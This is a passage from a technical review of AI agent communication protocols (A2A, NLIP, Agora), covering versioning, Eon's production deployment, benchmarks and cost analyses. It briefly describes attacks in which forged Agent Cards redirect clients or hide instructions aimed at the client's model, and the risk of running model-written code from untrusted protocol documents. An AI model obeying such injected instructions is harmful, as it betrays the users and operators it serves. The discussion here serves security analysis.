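Not every service follows this rule. Corti, whose interface supports only 1.0, treats a missing header as 1.0. An old client that sent no header would pass Corti's version check and then presumably fail when it called a method that no longer exists. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, documents an A2A interface that uses the old method names, returns an error for every request to cancel a task, and does not accept files.

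An agent can serve both kinds of client by listing an interface for each version on its card, and the toolkits now help with this. The Java toolkit has a new layer for 0.3, according to Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.CR1 Released*. But the toolkits moved to 1.0 at different times. Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) announced support in its .NET packages in late April, while the JavaScript toolkit reached 1.0 only on 22 July, four months after the freeze.

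Version 1.1 should cause less trouble, because the project's policy is to keep old field names working until the next major version, 2.0. Agents ignore corrections such as 1.0.1 when they compare the versions they support. But a client that asks for 1.1 will still get an error from an agent that supports only 1.0.

### What happened at Eon

*What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes A2A in daily use in detail. Eon, a cloud data company, built an assistant called Buzz that answers questions about a business's cloud systems, customer records, support tickets and sales calls. An orchestrator picks a specialist agent for each question and assembles the reply. The report is Eon's account of its own product, published by the foundation that hosts A2A, and it gives no error rates. But much of it covers things that went wrong, which makes it more informative than most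 accounts from users of a standard.

About twenty of Eon's specialists run inside a single service, where an ordinary function call is enough to reach them. Three had to run outside it. The first diagnoses faults, holds live-system passwords that Buzz should not have, and changes whenever the company's backend does. The second, the Eon agent, contains information about how each customer's data fits together, including what terms such as "active customer" mean, and changes whenever those definitions do. The third is any agent that a customer has built and wants to connect.

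Eon could have written its own connection for each of the first two, but not for an agent it had never seen. For that it needed a shared protocol that neither side had written specifically for the other. It chose A2A, and in August 2026 it was still running version 0.3.

Schifter found the Agent Card the most useful part of the protocol. Eon's software turns each card into a tool that the orchestrator's model can call, and the model decides when to call it by reading the skills and sample questions on the card. A customer's administrator can therefore add an agent by pasting in its address and credentials, without a code release from Eon. Eon also added a switch that sets whether the orchestrator may choose an agent by itself. Schifter says an agent that the orchestrator can choose turned out to be a different product from one that users can reach by name.

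This arrangement gives whoever writes the card some control over where questions go. An agent whose card overstates its abilities may attract questions it can't answer. Ghumare describes two deliberate attacks, both from work by the security company Palo Alto Networks. An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, or hide instructions to the client's model in the descriptions. Version 1.0 sets out how to sign a card, so a client can detect an altered copy. But a signature does not show that the signer is trustworthy or that the description is accurate.

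#### Who is asking, and where the answer came from

Eon had to add two things that A2A did not supply. One was the identity of the person asking, which matters because a term such as "active customer" can mean different things to different teams, and some users may see data that others may not. A2A lets the remote agent check which client is calling, but it has no standard field for the person the client is acting for. Eon therefore wrote the user's name and session into the context identifier, which the remote agent parses.

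As Schifter acknowledges, this works because Eon controls both ends. Version 1.0 advises clients not to make up context identifiers unless they know what the remote agent will do with them, and an agent that cannot accept one must reject the message. So the method may well fail with a customer's own agent, the case that led Eon to A2A. *Using A2A Extensions for Injecting Session State into ADK Agents exposed*, a post by Lukasz on Google's developer forum, describes a customer with a similar problem, whose agents worked well until the customer put them behind A2A and could not find a way to pass them session information.

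The other addition was provenance, a record of where an answer came from. Schifter's example is the sentence "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week". A reader cannot tell which tables the agent used, how recent they were or what counted as success, and the orchestrator repeats the number as fact.

A2A lets developers define extensions, so Eon defined one that carries a record of the database query, the definitions behind it, the age of each source and any caveats. The remote agent lists the extension on its card, the client asks for it in a header, and the agent sends the record with its text. Users can open the record to see how the agent got the answer. The orchestrator uses it to qualify its reply, and describes the data as only as fresh as the stalest source.

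If the record is malformed, the receiving software drops it and shows the text anyway. Schifter defends this on the grounds that agents released at different times often have mismatched schemas. But without the record, nobody can check the answer, which was the original problem. A2A has no register of extensions, so other companies' agents won't be able to interpret this one unless their developers learn about it from Eon.

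#### Three faults in production

The first problem came from the blocking reply. The agent that diagnoses faults sat behind a gateway that closed connections after sixty seconds. The agent worked when an engineer ran it locally, but through the gateway, any job that needed more than sixty seconds was cut off, and so was each retry. Eon switched to streaming, where regular status updates keep the connection active.

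The second was harder to see. When a remote agent failed, its error often arrived as an event with no text, and the software that prepared the orchestrator's context left out such events. With no sign of the failure in its context, the orchestrator's model answered from the information it already had. Every message had arrived and parsed correctly, yet the user got an invented answer. Eon now writes a sentence of text for every error. At first, this caused the orchestrator to keep mentioning a single failed request in later replies, so Eon had to instruct it to try the remote agent again each time.

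The third fault appeared about twenty minutes into a conversation. The remote agent stored the history under one context identifier and began to fail when the history no longer fitted in its model's context window. This looked like a bug in Eon's own code to the people there. A2A has no standard way for an agent to report that its context is full. Eon now adds a counter to the context identifier and increases it to start a new conversation with the same user.

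Handling all this took about four hundred lines of code on top of the standard toolkit. Schifter says that A2A added ways to fail, but that Eon would choose it again because the company can now update each of these agents without changing the others.

### Who supports it, and who uses it

A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026 (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, so the change in control was small. New versions are still decided at the same technical meetings.

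Google launched A2A with more than 50 partner companies, and by its first anniversary more than 150 organizations supported it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud services. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) adds that companies use it in supply chains, finance and mobile platforms.

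Rijo's article from November 2026 instead suggests that A2A use is limited. The caption to its main picture puts use at "only 5 of 22 AI firms". The figure is hard to interpret because the caption does not identify the firms or define what counts as using A2A. The firms may be in online advertising, which Rijo's publication covers.

The two figures do not necessarily conflict. A company can endorse a standard without using it, and a cloud provider can support A2A without many of its customers enabling it. Some adopters also use A2A only in a limited role. For example, IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's standards body, has published sample agents that rely mainly on MCP and use A2A for conversational queries.

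Google created A2A so that agents from different companies could pass work to each other, but neither figure measures how often they do. Even at Eon, two of the three agents behind A2A are Eon's own.

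## NLIP: ordinary language as the standard

A2A prescribes the stages of a task but leaves the request in ordinary language. The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) leaves the stages to ordinary language as well. Its envelope identifies the kind of content a message holds, such as English text or a photograph, and the agents settle everything else in conversation.

Researchers from IBM, Red Hat, SRI International and three universities began work on NLIP in June 2024, as Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues recount in *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (2026). Ecma International, the standards body for JavaScript, published NLIP on 10 December 2025 as five standards and a technical report. According to Ecma International (2025), one standard defines the messages and three cover ways to carry them: HTTP, WebSocket (which keeps a connection open in both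 directions) and AMQP (which works through brokers, programs that hold messages in queues). Anyone who claims to conform to NLIP must also follow the fifth, Ecma International's *Security profiles for Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), but developers have to work out how to meet its requirements. The technical report, Ecma International's *Explanatory guide to the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), contains the design philosophy and sample exchanges, and is not binding.

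### Three required fields

In NLIP, the trip planner's request could look like this:

```json
{
  "Format": "text",
  "Subformat": "English",
  "Content": "Book a flight from Chicago to Springfield on 12 March 2027 for at most $300, arriving before noon if possible.",
  "Submessages": [
    {
      "Format": "token",
      "Subformat": "conversation_trip-planner",
      "Content": "c-3"
    }
  ]
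}
```

Only `Format`, `Subformat` and `Content` are compulsory. The first two determine how the receiver should read the third. The core standard, Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), allows six formats:

| Format | Subformat | Content |
|---|---|---|
| text | A language, such as English | Ordinary language |
| structured | JSON, XML, HTML, a web address or a programming language | Data or code |
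| binary | A type and its encoding, such as a JPEG image | The encoded file |
| location | Text or GPS | A description or coordinates |
| token | Often "conversation" or "authentication" | A string that only its creator needs to understand |
| generic | The name of a private extension | Whatever the two sides have agreed |

Every conforming agent must accept English text, so any two agents have at least one format in common. An agent that receives code in a programming language it does not support should reply in text that it cannot use the code. This reply serves the same purpose as FIPA's `not-understood`, but a program needs a language model to recognise it.

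The token in the example identifies the conversation. The booking agent must return it unchanged with its answer, and can add a token of its own. An optional `MessageType` field can be set to `control` to mark a message about the service itself, such as a question about its privacy policy.

The envelope has no performative, message identifier or task state. If the booking agent replies, "Do you mean Springfield in Illinois or in Massachusetts?", it uses the same envelope as it would for "Your ticket is booked." An A2A client could tell the two replies apart by the task's state, but an NLIP client needs a model to tell whether the reply is a confirmation, a question or a refusal.

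NLIP's designers left tasks out on purpose. Sheffler, a member of the project, points out in *NLIP, Agents, and Protocols* (2025) that an A2A task ends with a result, whereas an NLIP conversation need not end. Xing and colleagues add that agents can follow any workflow if the protocol does not impose one. But the agents then have to arrange for themselves what A2A supplies. For example, the planner could attach its own token to each request so that the booking agent can detect duplicates, but NLIP does not require the booking agent to discard a second request with the same token.

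### Asking a service what it can do

An NLIP client asks a service in ordinary language what it offers or how long it keeps customers' data, because NLIP has no Agent Card.

*An Overview of the Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (Aiyagari, Babu and colleagues, 2025) describes a traveller who needs a taxi in an unfamiliar city. Today the traveller would probably have to install the local company's app. With NLIP, a general-purpose app tells the company that its user needs a car and gives a phone number. If the company has the number on record, it offers to charge the card on file and asks for the pickup and drop-off points. If not, it first asks for a card number. The same app handles both conversations without anyone having to program the difference into it.

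In the example, the customer sends the card's number, expiry date and security code in an ordinary sentence. Encryption protects them in transit, but the taxi company's model then reads them, and they may stay in its conversation history. The app sends the two places as separate submessages and explains in the text that the pickup point comes first. If the model overlooks that sentence, it may send the car to the wrong place. The final standard adds an optional `Label` field that can mark each place, but both sides still have to interpret the labels the same way.

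A device too small to run a model can use one running elsewhere, or ask the server to keep to a limited vocabulary. Limiting the vocabulary brings back something close to a fixed format, which the two sides must agree on in advance or work out during the exchange.

### When an agent changes

Xing and colleagues argue that, with fixed formats, even a small change at one end can break communication when different organisations develop their agents separately. In NLIP, each agent translates the natural-language text it receives into its own internal format. In an example from Ecma International's slides, *Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (2026), an agent sends the message "I am running on port 8000 locally". One receiver might store the host and port in separate fields, and another might combine them in a single address. Either can later change its format without notifying the other agents.

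IBM saw a practical benefit of NLIP in 2025, when it demonstrated two agents that diagnosed faults in telecom equipment and decided what to tell customers. The team could connect a console to the NLIP agents to show an audience what was happening, without further protocol work, whereas an older component needed a special interface.

The envelope can change too, so Ecma goes too far when it credits the envelope, in its announcement, with eliminating the problem of versions. In the draft that Aiyagari and colleagues describe, a client marked a control message by setting the `control` field to true. The final standard uses `MessageType` instead, yet one passage still describes how agents should answer a message with "control field set to true". A receiver that follows the new definition may not recognize an old client's question about privacy as a control message. Its model may well answer correctly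 because the question is in plain English, but software that routes control messages separately would miss it.

The larger problem is that mistakes become harder to detect. Ecma's slides include a registrar that lists agents and records whether each one's operations are idempotent. Agent B introduces itself as idempotent, but the registrar's model misreads this and records "false". B corrects the entry when the registrar reads it back. In another exchange, agent A cannot interpret the question about idempotency, yet when the registrar records "false" and reads the entry back, A confirms that it is correct.

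B's case is a good argument for reading entries back. A's is less reassuring, because A confirmed a statement about something it had just failed to understand. With a strict schema, A's registration would have failed because a required field was missing, and a developer would have had to deal with it. NLIP accepts the registration with an answer that may be wrong. It also doesn't require registrars to read entries back, so a less careful one would have kept the wrong entry for B.

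A program can check very little in an NLIP message. Ecma's schema, in a non-binding annex, limits `Format` to the six permitted values but accepts any string as the subformat and any JSON value as the content, so a location with the subformat "yesterday" and no content would pass. The schema also capitalises the field names. Ecma allows any capitalisation, but ordinary schema checkers are case-sensitive, so they would reject the lower-case names in the designers' taxi example.

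Xing and colleagues acknowledge the risk of "semantic drift", in which a message loses or changes meaning as it passes between systems. They recommend structured submessages, labels, references to ontologies and local validation rules where needed. These measures should help, but most depend on the kind of prior agreement that NLIP was meant to make unnecessary. For example, a booking agent can use a program to enforce the $300 limit only if it and the sender have already agreed which field holds the limit.

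There is little evidence of NLIP's use so far. AG2, a popular framework for building agents, added NLIP support in April 2026. Xing and colleagues cite AG2's more than one million downloads in March 2026 as an early sign of NLIP's growing footprint, but those downloads came before the support was added. Later download figures won't show how many developers use NLIP either, because they have to install the NLIP packages separately, according to AG2's *NLIP Agent*.

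### Timing a hop

In *The Cost of a Hop*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how long NLIP and A2A take to pass a message from one agent to the next. All four authors work for IBM or its subsidiary Red Hat. Both companies belong to the Ecma committee that wrote NLIP, and Sinha and Das also co-wrote the paper by Xing and colleagues. The workflow they timed closely resembles one of NLIP's own demonstrations. IBM has an interest in A2A too, since it merged its own protocol into A2A, and the study reports some results that favour A2A. Still, it would be good for a group with no part in either protocol to repeat the measurements.

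The workflow has three agents. The first receives the transcript of a spoken question, such as "Best beaches in Florida", from an outside service. It passes the text to the second, which uses a language model to choose suitable forums on Reddit. The third searches those forums through Reddit's programming interface. Sinha and colleagues timed the two hops between the agents but not the transcription.

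The workflow ran with NLIP's reference software, a2a-sdk (the official Python kit for A2A), and a second A2A library, Python-A2A. The tests used three Apple computers of different ages and ran every query five times with each library. An M2 Pro handled 10 queries, and an older M1 and a newer M3 Pro each handled 19. The M3 Pro also ran a test with 200 longer queries.

On the M2 Pro, the hop to the search agent, which does not call a model at this stage, took 7.9 ms with NLIP, 66.1 ms with a2a-sdk and 32.2 ms with Python-A2A. The whole pipeline, including the model's work, took 778, 859 and 781 ms respectively.

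Sinha and colleagues then split the time for a hop into three phases: creating the message, setting up the connection and sending. The table gives the time in milliseconds for each phase on the M1 and the total on both the M1 and the M3 Pro. The A2A totals include about 1 ms that falls outside the three phases.

| Software | Creation | Connection | Sending | Total, M1 | Total, M3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
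| NLIP | 0.06 | 2.56 | 4.62 | 7.24 | 7.55 |
| a2a-sdk | 0.13 | 62.71 | 5.21 | 69.10 | 31.51 |
| a2a-sdk with caching | 0.15 | 0.70 | 18.07 | 19.93 | 9.60 |
| Python-A2A | 0.07 | 7.36 | 21.94 | 30.84 | 35.21 |

Creating a message takes almost no time in any of them, so A2A's more elaborate structure does not explain why it is slower. Connection setup accounts for about 97% of the gap between NLIP and a2a-sdk on both machines. Before an A2A client sends its first message, it fetches and parses the Agent Card, checks what the other agent supports and sets up an HTTP client. a2a-sdk appears to repeat this work for every request. NLIP has no card to fetch and goes straight to the HTTP call. A2A's extra steps plausibly explain the gap, but Sinha and colleagues did not time them individually.

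#### A protocol and its implementations

Caching lets a2a-sdk reuse a connection, which cuts the connection phase to under 1 ms. But on the M1, sending time rose from 5 ms to 18 ms with caching, and NLIP remained 2.75 times as fast. On the M3 Pro, the increase was much smaller, and NLIP's lead shrank to 1.27 times. In the 200-query test on the M3 Pro, cached a2a-sdk took 9.5 ms on the light stage, compared with 8.8 ms for NLIP, and 9.0 ms on the other hop, compared with 10.5 ms. Sinha and colleagues could not explain the rise in sending time and had not yet documented the caching setup well enough for others to reproduce it.

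Caching changes the implementation, which is the program that follows the protocol's rules, but not the protocol itself. The implementation's developers decide, for example, whether to keep a connection open or build a new one each time. A difference in speed between two A2A libraries therefore reflects how their developers wrote them.

Python-A2A was about twice as fast as a2a-sdk on the two older machines. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it reuses Agent Cards and connections and waits for replies more efficiently, though they did not confirm this in the code. On the M1, Python-A2A connected in 7 ms but took 22 ms to send, and sending accounted for nearly three quarters of its gap with NLIP. Connection setup therefore explains why a2a-sdk is slow, but does not explain A2A's speed well in general. On the M3 Pro, Python-A2A was slightly slower than a2a-sdk in the 19-query test, which suggests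 that the twofold difference depends partly on the machine.

#### The protocol's share of the total

If a job involves *n* messages that take *h* milliseconds each, and everything else takes *w* milliseconds, the protocol's share of the total time is *nh* / (*nh* + *w*). On the M2 Pro, *w* was about 760 ms, nearly all of it model inference. The table applies that machine's hop times to the actual pipeline, which has two hops, and to a hypothetical one with the same model work and 50 light hops.

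| Software | Time per hop | Share with 2 hops | Share with 50 hops | Total with 50 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLIP | 7.9 ms | 2% | 34% | 1.2 s |
| Python-A2A | 32.2 ms | 8% | 68% | 2.4 s |
| a2a-sdk | 66.1 ms | 15% | 81% | 4.1 s |

The two-hop figures are estimates, and variation in the model's speed can easily hide differences this small. Two hops with Python-A2A should have taken 48 ms longer than with NLIP, but the measured pipelines differed by only 3 ms. The a2a-sdk pipeline took 81 ms longer than the NLIP one, or about 10%, which a user would hardly notice. The proportion shrinks as model calls get longer. If the model calls take 20 seconds in total, two a2a-sdk hops account for less than 1% of the total time.

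The 50-hop figures assume that the delays from each hop add up, which Sinha and colleagues did not test. A job with so many messages and so little model work is also unusual for agents. A developer could handle it with ordinary function calls, as Eon does inside its main service, or reuse the connections. At the M3 Pro's speeds, 50 hops would take 0.48 seconds with cached a2a-sdk and 0.38 seconds with NLIP.

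The study by Sinha and colleagues supports the claim that a thin envelope with little setup is quick to send. They also conclude that their results challenge the assumption that structured protocols are inherently faster than natural language. The experiment does not really test this, because both protocols carried text and the light stage, where NLIP did best, involved no model. In NLIP's design, a model at each end normally translates between the text and the agent's own data. If the search agent had needed a 500 ms model call to read its message, that call would have taken more than eight times as long as the time NLIP saved over a2a-sdk on the hop.

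The runs were also sequential, so the results don't cover what happens when many agents send messages at once. A2A's connection work might then become a bottleneck, or caching might reduce the work per message. NLIP ran without the extra authentication it would need to match A2A's, and production systems must adopt one of Ecma's security profiles, so NLIP may be slower in real use.

Sinha and colleagues did not compare the quality of the answers. ProtocolBench, an earlier benchmark, measures task success but does not include NLIP. Sinha and colleagues recommend A2A where a company needs strict data types, audit logs or predictable execution, and NLIP where agents exchange many quick messages. For the flight to Springfield, it matters much more that the booking agent picks the right city than that a hop takes 58 ms less.

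## Agora: agents that agree on a format as they go

With NLIP, a model normally has to interpret every message, even when the same two agents have exchanged hundreds like it. Agora keeps ordinary language for new and rare requests and moves common ones into fixed formats. The agents write these formats, and a model turns them into code. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) calls Agora a meta protocol because it covers how agents agree on a format, not what the format contains.

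### The trilemma

Marro and colleagues argue that no single format is versatile, efficient and portable at once, and call this the Agent Communication Trilemma. A versatile format can carry many kinds of message, an efficient one takes little computing and network traffic, and a portable one takes developers little effort to support.

Their examples make the conflict plausible. Developers can easily adopt open banking interfaces, which use a few familiar concepts, but these carry only banking data. RDF, a web standard for writing facts as linked statements, can describe almost anything, but developers have to program each agent to handle each vocabulary, as they did with FIPA's ontologies. (Marro later argued, in an email Moriondo quotes on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, that ontology-based languages are a poor fit for today's general-purpose agents.) Ordinary language covers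 any subject without that work but is inefficient because a model has to process each message.

These examples don't prove the trilemma, and the paper is slightly inconsistent about them. One passage presents RDF as versatile but laborious, and a later one lists it as the portable option. The conflict is also weaker than the word "trilemma" suggests. Portability is measured by human effort, so it no longer conflicts with versatility once a model can write the code for a new format. Efficiency depends on the average message, so an agent that mostly asks about the weather can be efficient with code only for weather queries. The conflict remains for rare requests, because writing code for a message sent only once takes more computation than it saves. Marro and colleagues accept this, and claim only that Agora "sidesteps" the trilemma.

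### From a sentence to a format

Suppose the trip planner books flights through the same booking agent every week. With Agora, their exchanges could develop like this:

1. The planner sends its first requests in ordinary language, and the booking agent's model reads them.
2. After several similar requests, the planner checks whether the booking agent or a shared database already has a suitable format. Agents can publish a list of the formats they support.
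3. If it finds none, the two agents negotiate one and write it up as a protocol document, a plain-text description of the messages.
4. In later messages, the planner refers to the document by its hash, a short string computed from the text. If the booking agent doesn't have the document, it downloads a copy and checks that the hash matches.
5. Once an agent's model has handled enough of these messages, it writes a routine, a piece of code that handles the rest without a model. Each side decides this separately, so a busy booking agent can use code while an occasional customer keeps using a model.
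6. If the code fails, the agents go back to a model and to ordinary language.

The protocol document for flights might contain this:

> The request is a JSON object with `from` and `to` (three-letter airport codes), `date` (YYYY-MM-DD) and `max_price_usd` (a number). The reply is a JSON object with `booked` (true or false), `price_usd` (a number) and `reason` (text, if `booked` is false).

Every Agora request has the same three fields. Before the negotiation, the planner leaves two of them empty:

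```json
{
  "protocolHash": null,
  "protocolSources": [],
  "body": "Book a flight from Chicago to Springfield, Illinois, on 12 March 2027 for at most $300."
}
```

Afterwards it fills in the hash and at least one address where the document can be found:

```json
{
  "protocolHash": "HASH",
  "protocolSources": ["ADDRESS"],
  "body": "{\"from\": \"ORD\", \"to\": \"SPI\", \"date\": \"2027-03-12\", \"max_price_usd\": 300}"
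}
```

Any change to the document changes its hash, so agents can identify formats without a central body to assign names. The planner can also reuse the document with a second booking agent it has never dealt with.

An agent that cannot use a format replies with the status `rejected`. Otherwise it replies with `success` or `failure`, and `failure` is only for errors that the document does not cover. The document covers the case of a full flight, so the booking agent returns `success` with `booked` set to false. A planner that read only the status would wrongly treat the flight as booked.

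Marro and colleagues demonstrated the negotiation with two models from 2024. A tour-booking agent running Llama 3 405B needed forecasts from a weather agent running GPT-4o. The tour agent proposed the field names, the weather agent added the date format, the units and four permitted weather conditions, and the tour agent accepted. Each agent then wrote its own routine, and no person took part.

### A network of 100 agents

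In a larger demonstration, 85 assistants sent requests to 15 servers that offered services such as taxis, hotel rooms and restaurant meals. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the servers used two kinds of database. Marro and colleagues generated 1,000 random queries and had a few assistants send most of them.

An assistant looked for an existing format after 3 exchanges with a server about the same type of task, and negotiated a new one after 5. A server requested a negotiation after 10 ordinary-language exchanges with any assistants. Three databases stored the protocol documents, and after every 10 queries, one of them shared its documents with its neighbours.

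The Agora network spent $7.67 on model calls. A comparison network that used ordinary language throughout spent $36.23, almost five times as much. The percentages in the table come from Marro and colleagues and add up to 99 because of rounding. The dollar figures are calculated from those percentages.

| Activity in the Agora network | Share of cost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in ordinary language | 54% | $4.14 |
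| Checking whether an existing format is suitable | 22% | $1.69 |
| Writing the code | 17% | $1.30 |
| Negotiating formats | 6% | $0.46 |

At the comparison network's average price per query, $4.14 pays for about 114 queries. Agora therefore seems to have cut spending on ordinary-language messages by nearly 90%, with part of the saving used to find, negotiate and implement formats.

The experiment's design favoured Agora. Each assistant sent at most three types of query, so the same requests recurred, and every task took a single round of communication. Some of the tools were simulated, such as the taxi service. Eight queries failed because Google's interface to Gemini did not respond, which also happened in the comparison network. Marro and colleagues compare only costs and do not report how often each network gave the right answer, so their results do not show whether lower costs came with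 more mistakes.

The researchers also observed what they call an emergent protocol. A restaurant agent that received an order asked a delivery service for a driver, and the delivery service checked the traffic with a third agent. No agent could see the whole chain. But the researchers had set up the links by hand, so each agent knew which others it could contact and what they were for. The agents worked out the message formats and decided when to use the links.

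### When negotiating pays

Let *m* be the price of a message that a model handles, *c* the price of one that code handles, and *N* the one-off cost of negotiating the format and writing the code. After *n* further messages, the agents have spent *nm* if they stayed with ordinary language and *N* + *nc* if they negotiated. Negotiating is cheaper when

*n* > *N* / (*m* − *c*)

In the weather demonstration, *N* was $0.043 and *m* averaged $0.020. Marro and colleagues treat *c* as zero. If *c* is $0.0001 instead, the result is 2.16, so the format pays for itself with the third message.

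Two further costs delay this. Agents have to check existing formats, and in the 100-agent network checking cost almost as much as negotiation and coding together. The same proportion here would raise *N* to about $0.084. Code also fails on some messages. If a share *f* of all messages goes back to a model, the average saving per message falls to (1 − *f*)*m* − *c*.

| One-off cost | Messages that go back to a model | Pays from message |
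|---|---|---|
| $0.043 | None | 3 |
| $0.043 | Half | 5 |
| $0.084 | None | 5 |
| $0.084 | Half | 9 |

Even in the worst of these cases, agents that make a booking every week recover the cost of negotiating in about two months. Cheaper models would hardly change the break-even point, because negotiating also consists of model calls. If all model prices fell by nine-tenths, the agents would break even after about the same number of messages, but each later message would save only a tenth as much.

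The calculation leaves out mistakes, which can cost much more than model calls. A wasted $280 ticket cancels the saving on about 14,000 messages, so the agents lose money by using code if it books the wrong city even once more per 10,000 messages than a model would. Marro and colleagues, however, expect code to make fewer mistakes than a model, for example by never confusing Celsius with Fahrenheit. Either way, the quality of the protocol document matters more than the price of a token for a format like this one.

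### Two readings of one document

Two agents can hold the same document, with the same hash, and still write code that behaves differently. Emilov (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Communication Protocols*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested how often this happens. In Emilov's system, DelftClaw, each agent has a model turn a shared document into code. Emilov then ran the resulting programs against one another, first with normal messages and then with awkward ones.

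Four of the documents were fixed in advance and ranged from a simple echo to a multi-part file transfer. Three Claude models compiled them into programs 360 times in all, and every program matched the documented behaviour of a version written by hand.

The results were worse when models wrote or extended the documents themselves, as Agora's agents do. Two programs compiled by the same model agreed in 79 to 96% of cases, depending on the protocol. When different models compiled the programs, they agreed in 76 to 92% of cases on three of the protocols but only 24% on file transfer. All the models came from one company, and Emilov wrote the test scenarios, so the exact rates may not carry over to other agents. But the contrast suggests that the models were more reliable at following a precise document than at writing one.

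To guard against misunderstandings, DelftClaw puts worked examples in every document, each with an input and the correct output. An agent runs its new code on them and goes back to plain messages if any example fails. In Agora these examples are optional. They take little effort and seem well worth requiring, though they catch only the misunderstandings that the document's writer thought to test for.

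*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing the vocabulary instead. Two agents give verdicts on sample events, and a term passes if they apply it the same way. But the method certifies only single terms, so two agents might agree on "high" and on "risk" and still differ on "high-risk". The paper also assumes that the agents report their verdicts honestly, and only sketches what they should do when a term fails.

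### Errors that become code

The weather document shows how an ambiguity can get into code. It defines the location as any string and gives "New York" as its example, without a country, so a request for the weather in "Springfield" would be valid. A model receiving this request might ask which Springfield the sender meant, but a simple routine would probably return the first match in its database.

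Agora uses the model again when a routine fails, but a forecast for the wrong city doesn't count as a failure. The reply is still valid, so both agents carry on. A stricter document would help, but even with the airport codes in the flight document, the sender still has to pick the right city.

Yuan and colleagues say that Agora's agents renegotiate when their assumptions clash, and send structured errors with advice on how to retry. In the 2024 specification, however, a reply contains only a status and a body, and there is no method for detecting that two agents hold different assumptions. Developers would have to add one, for example by having a model review a sample of the messages that code has handled.

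### Too many formats

In the 100-agent network, groups of agents sometimes developed similar formats independently. They could still communicate because the sender chose a format and the receiver adapted to it. But each extra format adds a document to check and perhaps a routine to write. Marro and colleagues spent more on checking formats than on writing code for them, even with only 15 servers.

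Formats also go out of date. A correction produces a new hash, so the old document remains valid for any agent that still accepts it. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) rates this and the lack of signatures on protocol documents as risks, and warns that diverging documents could halt a collaboration. It bases its ratings on the protocols' designs, not on recorded attacks. It also suggests that someone could alter a document undetected. The hash should normally prevent this, but it doesn't show who wrote the document or whether it is safe to use. Agora also uses SHA-1, and attackers can now construct two documents with the same SHA-1 hash. Emilov's prototype has the same weakness, and Emilov recommends SHA-256 instead.

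A more serious risk is that an agent may download a stranger's document, have a model write code from it and run that code. Agora specifies no limits on what the code can do. DelftClaw allows only a small part of the Python language, with no access to files or the network. Emilov did not test whether malicious code could get around these restrictions.

Few developers seem to use Agora itself. Its Python library, *agora-protocol*, is labelled an open beta on PyPI, at version 0.2.0, and DepScope lists a single release and two downloads a week. Research on the idea has continued. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes a project on whether agents that do not trust each other can design, negotiate and keep to rules that work like contracts.

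### ProtocolBench

Marro and colleagues compared Agora only with ordinary language. *ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the protocols A2A, ACP and ANP. ACP, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, treats each agent as a web service that other programs call over HTTP. ANP, the Agent Network Protocol, lets agents from different organisations find and authenticate each other on the open web, using identities that no central authority issues.

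IBM launched ACP in March 2025, but it was already being phased out when the first version of the benchmark appeared that October. Its repository, BeeAI's *Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)*, became read-only on 27 August, and in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*, Blair and Segal (2025) promised users help moving to A2A.

Du and colleagues kept the model (Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct), the prompts and the arrangement of agents the same, and changed only the protocol. They used four scenarios:

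- **Document questions.** A planner divides questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, among two, four or eight agents. A model grades the work from 1 to 5.
- **Queue.** A coordinator distributes 1,000 independent requests among four workers.
- **Crashes.** Eight agents in a ring each hold part of the information needed to answer questions. Every 120 seconds the test kills three of them, and they later rejoin.
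- **Security.** Two model "doctors" discuss ten medical cases while the test tries to intercept or weaken their connections.

| Result | ACP | A2A | ANP | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: average successes | 5.25 | 9.29 | 7.28 | 6.27 |
| Documents: average quality | 2.27 | 2.51 | 2.14 | 2.33 |
| Queue: total time (minutes) | 40.28 | 40.45 | 47.38 | 54.97 |
| Queue: mean time per request (seconds) | 9.66 | 9.70 | 11.36 | 13.14 |
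| Crashes: answer rate kept afterwards | 92.41% | 98.85% | 86.96% | 81.29% |
| Security: protections out of five | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Agora took 36.5% longer than ACP to finish the queue. The total time and the time per request reflect the same result, since each worker handles about 250 requests one after another. The difference between ACP and A2A was not statistically significant.

Du and colleagues' timings cast doubt on their explanation that Agora is slow because it chooses and validates a routine for each request. With four workers, encoding and decoding a message took 4 ms with Agora and 0.13 ms with ACP, but the two differed by nearly 3.5 seconds per request, about 900 times as much. The fastest request took 0.52 seconds with Agora and 0.24 with ANP, but 6.88 with ACP, using the same model. This suggests that the runs also differed in how the software queued or handled requests. As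 with the NLIP timings, some of the apparent difference between protocols may come from their implementations.

Agora also can't save model calls in the queue scenario, because each request needs a model to answer a question and a routine can't do that. In the document scenario, the planner has already fixed the workflow, so the agents have little to negotiate. These results show the overhead Agora's extra layer may add when agents don't need it. They do little to test Marro and colleagues' main claim, which concerns repeated requests that code can handle alone.

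The crash results also need care, because the agents found answers to only about 15% of questions even before the crashes. With A2A the rate fell from 14.74 to 14.57%, and with Agora from 14.91 to 12.12%. Du and colleagues use these rates as a sign of whether communication still works, not whether the answers are correct. Recovery took about eight seconds with every protocol, including a fixed two-second restart delay. The researchers think A2A's rate fell less because its connections hold almost no state, so an agent can resume as soon as it restarts, whereas ANP and Agora must rebuild sessions. Agora's perfect security score partly reflects the strict settings that Du and colleagues chose for it.

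#### Choosing a protocol automatically

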